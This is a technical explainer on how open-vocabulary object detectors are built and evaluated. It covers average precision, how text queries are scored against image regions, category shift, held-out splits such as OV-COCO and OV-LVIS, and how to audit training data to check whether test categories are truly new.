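# Testing whether vision systems can detect new categories that users name

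## How a vision system finds a category that the user names

Open-vocabulary object detection is the task of finding every instance in an image of a category that a user names in words. The user supplies a photograph and a query, which is a typed word or phrase, such as "bowl" or "yellow school bus", or a list of them. The system returns a box or an outline around each bowl or bus. Earlier detectors could find only a fixed set of categories, such as the 80 in COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. An open-vocabulary detector isn't restricted to a fixed set, so people can try it on categories that nobody marked in its training images. They have to measure whether it works on those categories, and they use measures from ordinary object detection to do so.

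### Boxes, confidence scores and average precision

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a category name and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. To judge the list, testers compare it with correct boxes that people have drawn by hand. A predicted box rarely matches a hand-drawn one exactly, so testers measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a hand-drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At 40 pixels too far, the IoU drops to 0.43. Under the common cut-off of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct and the second as an error.

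Now take a photograph of a kitchen table with four bowls and a vase. The query is "bowl", and the detector returns five boxes.

| Rank | Confidence | What the box covers | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | a bowl | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | a second bowl | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | the vase | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
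| 4 | 0.47 | a third bowl | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | a shadow | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and here it cannot exceed 0.75 because the fourth bowl never gets a box. The system reports only boxes whose confidence reaches the score threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the user sees three boxes, two on bowls and one on the vase. At 0.4, a box on a third bowl also appears, and precision and recall are both 0.75.

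Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a threshold. Testers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Each bowl found adds a strip a quarter wide and as high as the precision at that point, so the area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the vase had scored 0.40 instead of 0.64, AP would have been 75, because all three correct boxes would have ranked above both wrong ones.

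Real benchmarks pool the boxes from all their images, compute AP for each category, and average the results across categories. This average is often written mAP. AP50 is AP with the IoU cut-off at 0.5. Plain AP is usually the average over ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, as in *The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares open-vocabulary detectors. For systems that draw outlines, testers compute the overlap from the outlined pixels and call the result mask AP. AP has weaknesses that matter for new categories, but nearly every published result uses it.

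### From a fixed list to a typed name

A detector with a fixed list of categories ends in a classifier. The network first turns each candidate region of the image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises the region's appearance. The classifier stores a vector for each category. It multiplies the region vector by each category vector entry by entry, adds up the products (the dot product), and picks the category with the largest result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, write this calculation as S = OWᵀ, where the rows of O are the region vectors, the rows of W are the category vectors, and S contains the scores.

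Training sets the numbers in W from labelled boxes, so a category without boxes has no row in W and the detector cannot report it. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detection Using Captions*, Zareian, Dela Rosa and colleagues (2020) estimated that each category needs thousands of boxes, and that going from 600 categories to 60,000 would take 100 times the resources.

The system can instead compute the category's row from its name, using a text encoder, which is a network that turns words into a vector. If the encoder's vector for "bowl" is close to the vectors of regions that show bowls, it can replace the trained row. The formula becomes S = OPᵀ, where P comes from the text encoder, and a user can add a category just by typing its name.

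This possibility divides categories into base categories, whose instances people marked with boxes in the detector's training images, and novel categories, whose instances nobody marked. In *DeCo-DETR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) formally require that every training label belong to the base set, that the two sets share no categories, and that the detector choose among both sets at test time. Because the definition concerns only boxes, a novel category may still have appeared in captions or unlabelled pictures, and it often has when the training data comes from the web.

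The first attempts allowed no such help. *Zero-Shot Object Detection* (Bansal, Sikka and colleagues, 2018) used existing word vectors, computed from text alone, in which words of related meaning lie close together. It trained a projection from each region's features into the same space, using 48 COCO categories, and tested on 17 others. A detector trained on "hand" and "arm" could place "shoulder" somewhere near them. The approach had two problems. First, a few dozen training categories leave most of the word space without examples. Second, an unlabelled region may be sky or an object of a novel category, so a detector that learns to treat unlabelled regions as background can miss the objects it should find.

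Zareian and colleagues, who introduced the term "open-vocabulary detection", dropped the ban on outside help. Their detector, OVR-CNN, first learned words from captioned images. Captions do not indicate which region a word refers to, so training pulled each word's vector towards the regions of the picture that fitted it best, and pushed captions away from pictures they did not belong to. OVR-CNN then learned to draw boxes from examples of the base categories. On novel categories, it reached an mAP of 27, compared with 10 for the best zero-shot method.

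Captions then became the main source of words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presented CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that share a single vector space. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions, raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, but it matches text to whole images and does not draw boxes around objects.

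In *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2021) joined CLIP to a detector to make ViLD. They tested it on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, and treated the 337 rarest as novel. AP on the novel categories was 3.0 with word vectors learned from text alone and 10.1 with CLIP's text vectors, which is strong evidence that the text encoder must be trained on words and pictures together. The complete system reached 16.1, which is 3.8 points more than a comparable detector trained on boxes for the same categories. The comparison somewhat favors ViLD, because rare categories by definition have few boxes to train on.

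Most of the difficulty in detecting a new category is in naming the objects rather than drawing boxes around them. Gu and colleagues trained the part of the detector that proposes regions once with boxes for the novel categories and once without, and allowed it 300 proposals per image. It recovered 50.9% of the novel objects when trained with those boxes and 48.3% when trained without them. A network that has learned to find the edges of bowls and chairs can evidently draw boxes around many other objects.

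Later work mostly stopped holding categories back, and "zero-shot" changed its meaning. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any test on a dataset whose own training images the detector did not use. The detector scored 52.5 AP on COCO under that definition, but a COCO category can still be a base category if another dataset supplied training boxes for it.

### How similarity becomes a score

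ViLD compares a region's vector e with a name's vector t by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

sim(e, t) = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator is the dot product and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. ViLD then divides every similarity by a small number τ, the temperature, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1, an operation called softmax:

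score of name i = exp(sim(e, tᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(e, tⱼ) / τ)

The sum runs over all the names in the query. ViLD also includes one learned vector for "background", which gets the score for regions that match no name. The example below omits this vector.

In a simplified example with two entries per vector, suppose the region around the vase has the vector (3, 4), of length 5. The query lists three names: "vase" at (5, 12), of length 13; "bowl" at (4, 3), of length 5; and "cup" at (12, 5), of length 13.

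| Name | Cosine similarity | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vase | (15 + 48) / 65 = 0.969 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| bowl | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.960 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| cup | (36 + 20) / 65 = 0.862 | below 0.001 | 0.15 |

The similarity score for "vase" is less than 0.01 higher than the score for "bowl". At a temperature of 0.01, the value in ViLD, this small difference becomes a clear preference for "vase", while at 0.1 the two names score almost equally. The temperature doesn't change the order of names within a region, but it determines how confident the detector appears.

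Softmax makes the scores sum to 1, so each name's score also depends on the other names in the list. Without "vase" in the query, the same region with the same vector scores above 0.999 for "bowl". GLIP, by Li and colleagues, instead applies a function to each dot product separately, so the names don't affect each other's scores at this last step. A confidence of 0.7 may therefore mean different things in two detectors.

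### Where the words meet the image

Current systems differ mainly in the point at which the query enters the computation.

An alignment-based detector uses the category names only in its last step, when it compares them with image regions. In ViLD, a proposal network suggests regions that might hold an object of any kind, and the detector computes one vector for each. Separately, the text encoder processes each category name inside short templates, such as "a photo of {category} in the scene", and the resulting vectors are averaged. The detector then compares regions with names using the formula above. To prepare the region vectors for categories without boxes, Gu and colleagues trained them to match the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for the same regions cropped from the image, whatever the crops show.

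OWLv2, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, also computes its image features without the query. When Zhang and colleagues removed an object's name from the text, OWLv2's image features and its scores for the remaining names did not change. So a tester can compute the image features once and compare them with as many names as the test requires.

Fusion-based detectors mix the words into the image features before scoring any box. GLIP takes all the category names in a single line of text, which for the 80 categories of COCO runs from "person. bicycle. car." to "toothbrush". A language model encodes the line, and an image network encodes the picture. In the last few layers, the two exchange information through cross-attention. Each region adds to its own vector a weighted mixture of the word vectors, with the largest weights on the words that match it best, and each word receives a mixture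 of the regions in the same way. GLIP then takes the dot products between regions and words to get the scores. If a name is split into several pieces, such as "tooth" and "brush", GLIP averages their scores to get the score for the whole name. Li and colleagues point out that without the exchange, the model would only compare two separate encodings at the end, as alignment-based detectors do.

Grounding DINO carries the mixing further, in three places:

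- Six layers of cross-attention enrich the image features with the words and the words with the image.
- The detector then picks its candidates. The image features cover more than 10,000 positions; for each, the detector takes the largest dot product with any piece of the query, and it keeps the 900 positions that score highest.
- Six more layers refine each candidate's box and vector, and in every layer the candidate draws on the image and on the query again.

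The query thus influences which places in the image become candidates. Liu and colleagues saw a risk in joining unrelated names into one text, so they blocked attention between the names inside the text encoder, but the names still interact through the image features. Deleting one name from the query can therefore change the boxes that the detector returns for the others, although it does not have to. Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors that use the text while processing the image, and neither lost accuracy when the list became shorter.

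General vision-language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants that accept pictures, write their detections as text instead of computing them with a detection formula. The model encodes the image as a series of vectors, places them in one sequence with the words of the request, and generates an answer piece by piece. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, writes the corners of each box as numbers in its answer, and a short program extracts them. The user can phrase the request freely and include conditions that a list of names could not express. However, the written list of boxes may not include confidence scores, which a tester needs to rank the boxes and compute AP.

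Such a model can also indicate a place without writing coordinates as text. *Molmo 3*, the research institute Ai2's announcement of an open vision-language family released on 3 December 2026, describes special output tokens that select locations directly from the image features. When Ai2 replaced this mechanism with written coordinates, performance fell. The mechanism makes Molmo 3 somewhat more like the dedicated detectors, which also score parts of the image instead of describing their position in numbers.

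### What systems of late 2026 do

The best-documented dedicated system is SAM 3, built at Meta by Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025). The user enters a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and the system outlines every matching instance in an image or short video. If the phrase alone does not produce the intended result, the user can add example boxes marked as right or wrong.

SAM 3 is a fusion-based detector. One pretrained model encodes both the image and the phrase, and a fusion stage mixes the phrase into the image features. SAM 3 then uses the mixed features to give each of a set of candidates a box, an outline and a yes-or-no score for whether it matches the phrase. It also estimates whether the named thing is in the image at all, and multiplies every candidate's score by this presence score. Each decision concerns a single phrase, so SAM 3 doesn't choose between a list of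 names for a region as ViLD does.

Much of the advance came from data. Carion and colleagues alternated between training the model and using it to propose outlines, which people and AI checkers then accepted, rejected or sent for correction. The resulting training set has 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines, and another set, which no person checked, has 38 million phrases. On LVIS, SAM 3 reached a mask AP of 48.8, against a previous best of 38.5. Meta reports that SAM 3 reaches 75 to 80% of human performance on SA-Co, a benchmark of 207,000 phrases that Carion and colleagues built. Training on outlines for millions of phrases also makes it harder to separate base categories from novel ones, because few everyday nouns are still new to the model.

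Meta released SAM 3.1, an update for video, on 27 March 2026, according to the release notes of *SAM 3*. The system now follows many objects jointly instead of one by one, and Meta's *SAM 3.1* model page reports that it is about seven times faster with 128 objects, with no loss of accuracy. Neither page reports a change in how well the system recognises new names in still images.

Molmo 3, a general model available with 4 or 8 billion parameters, marks what a description refers to with points, outlines or three-dimensional boxes. It also estimates whether the thing described is present. In Ai2's tests, it beats every other vision-language model tested at pointing to the same place across several views of a scene, and it leads the open models that can produce outlines.

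It is harder to tell how well the strongest closed models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, detect categories that users name, because their makers tend to publish other kinds of results. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical space, ahead of every other frontier model. That score does not measure the precision or recall of the boxes Argon would draw for a category that a user has just named.

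## Why categories named by users are a demanding test of robustness

The makers of a detector can measure how well it detects the categories they trained it on. But users of an open-vocabulary detector can type any other category, and those measurements may be a poor guide to how well the detector will find it. How poor a guide they are depends on what has changed since training.

### Three changes between training and use

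A labelled image pairs a picture, x, with a category, y. After training, the pictures, the frequency of each category, and the set of categories can each change.

An image shift, which most papers call covariate shift, is a change in the pictures alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a car does not. Formally, P(x), the distribution of pictures, changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each category given the picture, stays the same.

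A change in how often categories appear is a label shift. For example, bowls might be a tenth of the objects in the training images but half of the objects in a restaurant kitchen. The bowls look the same as before, so P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not.

A category shift, or semantic shift, occurs when the categories themselves change between training and testing. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as having no labels in common between the training and test sets, which means that every test category had probability zero in training. Tests of open-vocabulary detectors usually mix base and novel categories, so only the novel ones meet this condition.

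Category shift and image shift can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. A pencil drawing of an unfamiliar tool combines a large shift of each kind.

### Why guarantees that assume shared labels do not help

Suppose a detector misses 5% of cups and 30% of bowls, and its training images contained nine cups for every bowl. On similar images it misses 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5% of objects. In a kitchen with equal numbers of cups and bowls, it will miss 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5%. Nobody has to label a new image to work this out, because label shift leaves the appearance of each category alone and the old miss rates still hold. The general method multiplies each category's contribution to the error by a weight:

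w(y) = P_test(y) / P_train(y)

The weight is 5 for bowls and 0.56 for cups. A similar calculation works for image shift, with a weight for each kind of picture, as long as the training images included every kind that appears later.

If vases now make up 40% of the objects and cups and bowls share the rest equally, the weight for vases would require dividing by zero, because P_train(vase) is zero. The overall miss rate is 0.6 × 17.5% + 0.4 × m, where m is the miss rate for vases. Measurements on cups and bowls don't limit m, so the overall miss rate could be anything from 10.5% to 50.5%.

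Unlabelled pictures from the new setting are not enough to solve the problem. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, studied a learner that has labelled examples of the old categories and unlabelled pictures from the new setting, and must pick out the members of one new category. They proved that for every algorithm there is a case in which its expected error is at least 50%, even though a perfect classifier exists for that case. An odd-looking picture may show a new thing or a familiar thing under new conditions, and the learner may be unable to tell which from the unlabelled pictures. Chaudhari and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the new category is fully separable from the old ones and that the old ones appear only in forms that training covered. Even when the old categories change only in frequency, *Domain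 Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) needs similar assumptions.

These theorems concern a learner that does not have the new category's name. A query supplies the name, and Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, worked out what can then replace the missing labels. In their analysis of systems like CLIP, captions form a bridge: pre-training connects pictures with captions, and the wording of the query connects captions with categories. The error has three parts:

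- Prompt bias is the mismatch between the wording of the query and the data used for pre-training and testing.
- Residual dependence is what a picture reveals about the category beyond what its caption conveys.
- Estimation error comes from having a limited number of captioned pictures and query wordings.

A caption such as "dinner with friends" conveys almost nothing about the ladle on the table, so residual dependence for "ladle" would be high. The theory therefore offers guarantees for new names, but they depend on the pre-training data, which testers often cannot inspect. It also covers only predictions about whole images, not drawing boxes.

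### What goes wrong when a category has no boxes

Later detectors share a problem with the first zero-shot ones, which is that training treats unmarked objects as background. If annotators mark the people in street photographs but never the umbrellas, the detector learns to give umbrellas low confidence, even if it can outline them well.

In *OV-DQUO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this background suppression. In their example, a detector gave a person a confidence of 0.75 and an umbrella 0.25, while CLIP gave both 0.99. They then used a CLIP-type model to label boxed objects from 17 novel COCO categories. AP50 was 74.1 with hand-drawn boxes and 41.5 with the detector's boxes and confidence scores. It rose to 59.1 when they kept the detector's boxes but adjusted each confidence score according to the box's overlap with a hand-drawn one.

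Up to 17.6 of the 32.6 lost points came from confidence. The share due to background suppression is probably smaller, since the adjustment also corrects ordinary ranking mistakes that a detector makes on any category. Gu and colleagues found that box drawing carries over well to new categories. This experiment shows that a system can still rank a box too low to be useful, even when the box and its name are right.

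Training can reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues used a separate detector to find unmarked objects in the training images and paired them with the text "a photo of an object", which raised novel AP50 from 41.7 to 43.3. Two further changes raised it to 45.6. Pushing novel categories away from background during training is a more direct remedy, but it can make detection worse. In *Partition, Refine, and Detect* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), this step lowered novel AP50 from 47.4 to 45.6 because some of the supposed background contained novel objects.

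Low confidence matters more when a user has just named a category, because there are no labelled images for choosing a score threshold. For a base category, a tester can run the detector on labelled images and raise the threshold until false alarms become tolerable. If the tester reuses a base-category threshold of 0.5 for the new name, the umbrella at 0.25 disappears while the person at 0.75 stays. AP can miss this failure because it depends only on the order of the boxes within a category. Halving every score for "umbrella" leaves its AP unchanged but may push every box below the threshold, so that the user sees none of them.

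When examples of a category are lacking, the threshold can be set using images that should not match. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, did this for 37 vision-language models that compare whole images with phrases. They took 2,000 reference images from four standard datasets, including handwritten digits and pets, and recorded each image's highest similarity to any of 553 target phrases. They then set each model's threshold so that only about 5% of the reference images exceeded it. This limits false alarms on images like the reference ones, but may not on very different images, such as crowded streets. The method also doesn't measure how many real instances fall below the threshold.

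Users can also name categories from the long tail, the many categories that rarely appear in pictures. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) lists results on the LVIS dataset for detectors that had not trained on it. YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, scored 39.0 AP on frequent categories and 26.4 on rare ones, and a small version of Grounding DINO scored 32.7 and 18.1. An average over categories can hide much larger differences. If a detector scores 60 on each of ninety categories and 5 on each of ten others, its mean is 54.5, far above the score for any of the ten that a user might need.

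Even a frequent category demands several abilities. For the query "ladle", the system has to know the word and tell a ladle from a serving spoon. Zhang, Teng and colleagues found that training on base categories alone makes look-alikes harder to separate. The base categories spread out in the vector space and absorb similar novel ones, so the novel category "knife" became entangled with the base categories "fork" and "spoon". The system must also find every ladle, including any that are half hidden in a drawer, and return no boxes when there is no ladle. A classifier that picks the best name for a whole image from a list only needs to know the words and separate the look-alikes.

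### Finding named objects and flagging unnamed ones

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for two tasks. In the first, the user names a novel category and the system must find its instances. In the second, the system must flag an object that matches nothing in the query as unknown, instead of giving it the nearest available name. A car whose detector looks for "car", "traffic light" and "traffic sign" faces the second task when a ladder lies on the road.

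*OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) includes both tasks in one definition. The detector must recognise categories that had bounding boxes in the training data and categories it knows only by name, and it must put everything else into a single extra class. That class doesn't specify what an object is, so a system can do well on it without understanding any new word.

Even a model trained on much of the web can encounter unknown objects. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model is limited by the categories listed in the query, much as earlier models were limited by their training categories. In the earlier softmax example, the vase became a confident "bowl" once "vase" was removed from the query. To measure such errors, Miller and colleagues ran seven detectors on COCO images and removed from each query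 every category that the image contained, so that any detection was a mistake. They compared these mistakes with the correct detections from ordinary queries. With the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, at most about one detection in five was correct.

Performance at ordinary detection did not predict how well a detector's confidence scores separated correct detections from mistakes. ViLD had the highest ordinary AP50 of the seven detectors, at 46.4, but its confidence scores were the worst at this separation. All seven are several years old, so the figures do not describe current systems, but the two tasks are still different.

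Li, Xiang and colleagues write that when the query leaves out an object, the detector tends to give it the name of a listed category that it resembles, or to ignore it if it resembles none. They gave YOLO-World the names of some categories plus the word "object", which was meant to catch everything else. It found 16.6% of the unlisted objects on a benchmark built from COCO and a similar dataset, and 2.1% in driving scenes.

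In the same experiment, YOLO-World could find many of these objects under their own names but not under the word "object", so these figures should not count against its ability to find named objects. Li and colleagues added the missing names in three groups, without retraining the detector, and it reached an AP of 48.1, 40.7 and 33.9 on the three groups. A category's AP cannot be higher than its recall, because precision cannot exceed 1, so average recall on each group must have been at least about as high as the AP.

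To improve the flagging, Li and colleagues built a text vector for "unknown" by subtracting a multiple of the average listed name from the vector for "object":

w_unknown = w_object − α · w̄ / ‖w̄‖

Here w̄ is the average of the listed names' vectors and α sets how much of it to remove. The subtraction directs the search away from things that already have a name. They also retuned the vectors for the listed names and trained a small module for each listed category to reject look-alikes. Together, these changes raised the share of unlisted objects found from 16.6% to 73.5% without teaching the system the name of any unlisted object. AP on the listed categories barely changed, from 71.9 to 72.1.

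*WayPOP* (2026), a benchmark for tracking objects across panoramic views, also uses words to test whether systems flag unknown objects. Because nobody can list every unknown category, it prompts open-vocabulary systems with generic terms such as "obstacle", "debris" and "road hazard" alongside the known names. A good result suggests that a system can flag unexpected objects, but it is weak evidence that the system would draw the right boxes if a user named one of them.

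Detecting that an input is unfamiliar does not show which kind of shift has occurred. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) examined methods that give each image a single unfamiliarity score. The scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but the scores for new categories overlapped heavily with the scores for altered pictures of old categories. Jaziri and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, different kinds of unfamiliar data can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score.

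### Robustness as a drop and accuracy as a level

Robustness is how little a score drops when conditions change, and accuracy is the score itself. For category shift, the simplest measure of the drop is AP on base categories minus AP on novel ones. Two invented detectors show how far robustness and accuracy can diverge:

| Detector | Base AP | Novel AP | Drop in points | Drop as a share of base AP |
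|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| B | 36 | 34 | 2 | 6% |

B is much more robust, but A is more accurate on both kinds of category, so a user who wants the most accurate boxes should choose A. A very bad detector can look perfectly robust, because one that scores 3 on both base and novel categories has no drop.

Published results contain similar contrasts. In the COCO comparison that Zhang and colleagues compiled for *Partition, Refine, and Detect*, the detector SIC-CAD has an AP50 of 45.7 on base categories and 43.3 on novel ones, and CLIPSelf has 64.1 and 44.3. Their novel scores differ by one point, but their drops from base to novel are 2.4 and 19.8. Ranking them by drop alone would put CLIPSelf lower because it is better at the base categories.

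The simple drop can also mislead because the novel categories may be harder for reasons unrelated to novelty, such as objects that are smaller or more often hidden. A tester can check this by training the same detector again with boxes for the novel categories. If detector A then scored 50 on them, 10 of its 18 lost points would reflect harder categories and 8 would reflect the missing boxes. The comparison is fair only if the retrained detector has enough boxes, and ViLD's box-trained counterpart had too few for the rare LVIS categories.

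### Whether any names are still new

The main objection to this approach is that few names are new to a model trained on web-scale data. Lin, Bai and colleagues go further and argue that novelty by category is ill-defined for vision-language models and impossible to verify. These models are trained on an open-ended range of overlapping concepts, with no fixed list to check a name against, and many developers do not release the data. Chaudhari and colleagues also note that without access to the pre-training data, outsiders cannot assemble categories that are certain to be new.

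Lin and colleagues built a test from common categories. They selected objects that are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form, and made about 40,000 yes-or-no questions from them. Ten vision-language models still performed markedly worse on these objects than on ordinary ones. This makes failures, as well as successes, harder to interpret. If a detector misses a novel object in the corner of a picture, it may have done so because the object was incidental rather than because it was new, and it might have missed a cup in the same place.

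Luo, Yang and colleagues keep the idea of new concepts but define novelty separately for each model. A concept in a given picture counts as out-of-distribution if the model's similarity score does not exceed its threshold. On their harder set of images, the 37 models recognised between 0.5% and 59.6% of the concepts. Models released in 2025 averaged 52.4%, only one point above those from 2024. Much therefore remains difficult, although Luo and colleagues chose the harder images partly for their low similarity scores on a CLIP model. But under their definition, any concept a model fails to recognise counts as new, even if it is a familiar one in a confusing picture. A concept that was absent from training counts as known if the model recognises it. The definition therefore cannot be used to tell whether a success came from generalisation or from exposure.

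The objection is strongest against the claim that a detector can handle concepts that were absent from its training data in any form. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a detector can draw boxes for categories that appeared in training only in captions or unmarked pictures. That ability is useful, and withholding boxes during training does test it. Some methods openly rely on such exposure. Zhang, Teng and colleagues generate pictures from the names of the novel categories and train on them, so these categories are novel only in that nobody drew boxes around real examples.

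Determining whether a detector generalises to new concepts or relies on earlier exposure to them requires training data that outsiders can search. A tester could count how often each category appears there, in text and in pictures, and then compare categories that differ in exposure but are similar in size, clutter and number of look-alikes. A more convincing test would be a controlled experiment in which researchers train two copies of a detector on the same data, except that they remove every caption and picture of certain categories from one copy's data, and then test both copies on those categories. If the two scored about the same, the detector would be generalising to new concepts. If the copy without exposure did far worse, the other copy's success would depend largely on having been trained on those categories.

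## Choosing categories and checking that they are new

A tester has to decide in what sense the categories must be new, and then check that they are. Published tests mostly use the weakest sense, which is that nobody drew boxes around those objects in the training images.

### Never boxed, never captioned, never seen

For the category "ladle", "never boxed" means that no training image has a box around a ladle. "Never captioned" means that no text paired with a training image contains "ladle" or a synonym. "Never seen" means that no training image shows a ladle, even one that no text names.

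A category can be new in one of these ways and not in another. Photographs of kitchens show many ladles that no caption mentions, and a caption can mention a ladle that is outside the frame. A text encoder may also have learned the word from text alone, as BERT did, the language model inside Grounding DINO. What a correct box around a ladle shows therefore depends on what the training data contained:

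| What training contained | What a correct box around a ladle shows |
|---|---|
| Boxes around ladles | The detector can find a familiar category in a new picture |
| Pictures of ladles with captions that name them, but no boxes | It can draw boxes for a word learned from captions |
| Pictures of ladles without the word, and the word in other text | It can connect a word and a shape that it learned separately |
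| The word in text, but no pictures of ladles | It can work out roughly what a ladle looks like from related words |
| Neither the word nor any pictures | It guessed, perhaps from other words in the query or from what else was in the image |

A restaurant that wants a robot to find ladles doesn't need ladles to be new in any of the stronger senses. But to claim that a detector generalises to unfamiliar concepts, a researcher needs to test it on categories that meet at least the standard in the fourth row, and few published tests come close to that.

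### The standard held-out splits

Most published scores for novel categories come from two splits, OV-COCO and OV-LVIS. OV-COCO has 48 base and 17 novel categories, and leaves out the other 15 of COCO's 80. OV-LVIS uses COCO's photographs with the finer LVIS labels. Its 866 frequent and common categories are base, and its 337 rare ones are novel.

The 17 novel categories in OV-COCO include "cat", "dog" and "bus". They can count as novel because the split removes only their boxes from the training data. A photograph of a cat on a chair can stay in the training set with a box around the chair but none around the cat. CLIP, or whatever model supplies the word vectors, has probably learned from many captions about cats. The split therefore tests the case in the second row of the table above.

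With only 17 novel categories, each contributes about 6% of the average. If a new method gains 34 points on "bus" and nothing on the other 16, its novel score rises by 2 points, which is a respectable improvement in this literature. A tester should therefore publish the score for each category. OV-LVIS has enough categories to avoid this problem, but its novel categories are those that appear in few LVIS photographs, and they may still be common in web captions.

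### What else training may contain

The splits determine which boxes a developer may use, but not what other information is allowed. Wang and colleagues, who built the detector DeCo-DETR, sort published methods into four protocols. All four allow base-category boxes and large collections of captioned pictures from elsewhere. The table shows what each protocol adds. It also gives AP50 on the novel COCO categories for DeCo-DETR and for CAKE, an earlier detector they compare it with.

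| Protocol | What it adds | DeCo-DETR | CAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (V-OVD) | Nothing about the novel categories | 41.3 | 38.2 |
| Caption-based (C-OVD) | Captions of the training photographs themselves | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Generalised (G-OVD) | The names of the novel categories | 47.1 | 39.1 |
| Weakly supervised (WS-OVD) | Captions, names, and labels stating which categories each photograph contains | 45.5 | 41.8 |

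Under the caption-based protocol, the photograph of the cat on the chair may come with the sentence "a cat asleep on a chair". Under the generalised protocol, developers know before training that "cat" will be a test category. They can run CLIP over the training photographs, box the regions that match "cat", and train the detector on those machine-drawn boxes. Under the weakly supervised protocol, a person has confirmed that the photograph contains a cat.

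DeCo-DETR scored 5.8 points higher under the generalised protocol than under the vanilla one, with no additional hand-drawn boxes. That difference exceeds its 3.1-point lead over CAKE under the vanilla protocol, so scores from different protocols should not be ranked together. A looser protocol doesn't always raise scores, though. DeCo-DETR scored slightly lower with image labels than with names alone.

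Even the vanilla protocol allows a lot of information about novel categories into training. To train DeCo-DETR, Wang and colleagues had LLaVA, a general vision-language model, describe each region in the training images, and kept the descriptions that CLIP judged to fit. LLaVA can describe a cat as a cat even if the training annotations include no box for it. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter one, AP50 rose from 30.1 to 38.2 on novel categories and from 52.1 to 55.5 on base ones. Much of the novel score evidently depends on what LLaVA has already learned, which the protocol does not limit. The training equations also include a predictor that has one output for every base and novel category and learns to match CLIP's scores, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that information about novel categories is unavailable.

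An earlier stage of a detector's training can also include boxes for the "novel" categories. In *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection Through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment*, Zhang, Simoulin and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a detector called VLDet on Objects365, which has boxes for 365 categories, and then trained it further on the 48 base categories of COCO. The larger version scored 58.7 on the novel categories and 53.9 on the base ones. Most other detectors in their comparison did much worse on the novel categories than on the base ones. ViLD, for example, scored 27.6 on novel categories and 59.5 on base ones.

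The categories may not have been new, which would be a simpler explanation for the result than the strong generalisation Zhang and colleagues see in it. Pre-training used all 365 Objects365 category names, including "cat", "dog" and "bus". On LVIS, whose rare categories Objects365 covers less well, VLDet scored 24.8 on the novel categories and 48.0 on the frequent ones. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues marked the scores of two rival detectors as not truly zero-shot because those detectors had trained on COCO. A test of novel categories needs a check for shared categories as well as the check for shared images that they made there.

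### How to audit exposure

A tester who has access to the training data can check each proposed category in six steps.

1. List every dataset and every helper model that contributed to the detector. A helper model is one that wrote captions, proposed boxes or scored regions, as LLaVA and CLIP did for DeCo-DETR.
2. Search the box labels of all the datasets for the category's name, its synonyms, and broader and narrower terms. If the proposed category is "mug", the boxes labelled "cup" probably contain mugs.
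3. Search the captions for the same terms, including plurals, common misspellings and other languages. Read a random sample of the matches to see how many really refer to the category.
4. Search the pictures for the object itself, because many pictures show it without naming it.
5. Look for near-duplicates of the test images among the training images, and for other photographs of the same physical objects.
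6. Publish the counts together with the detection scores.

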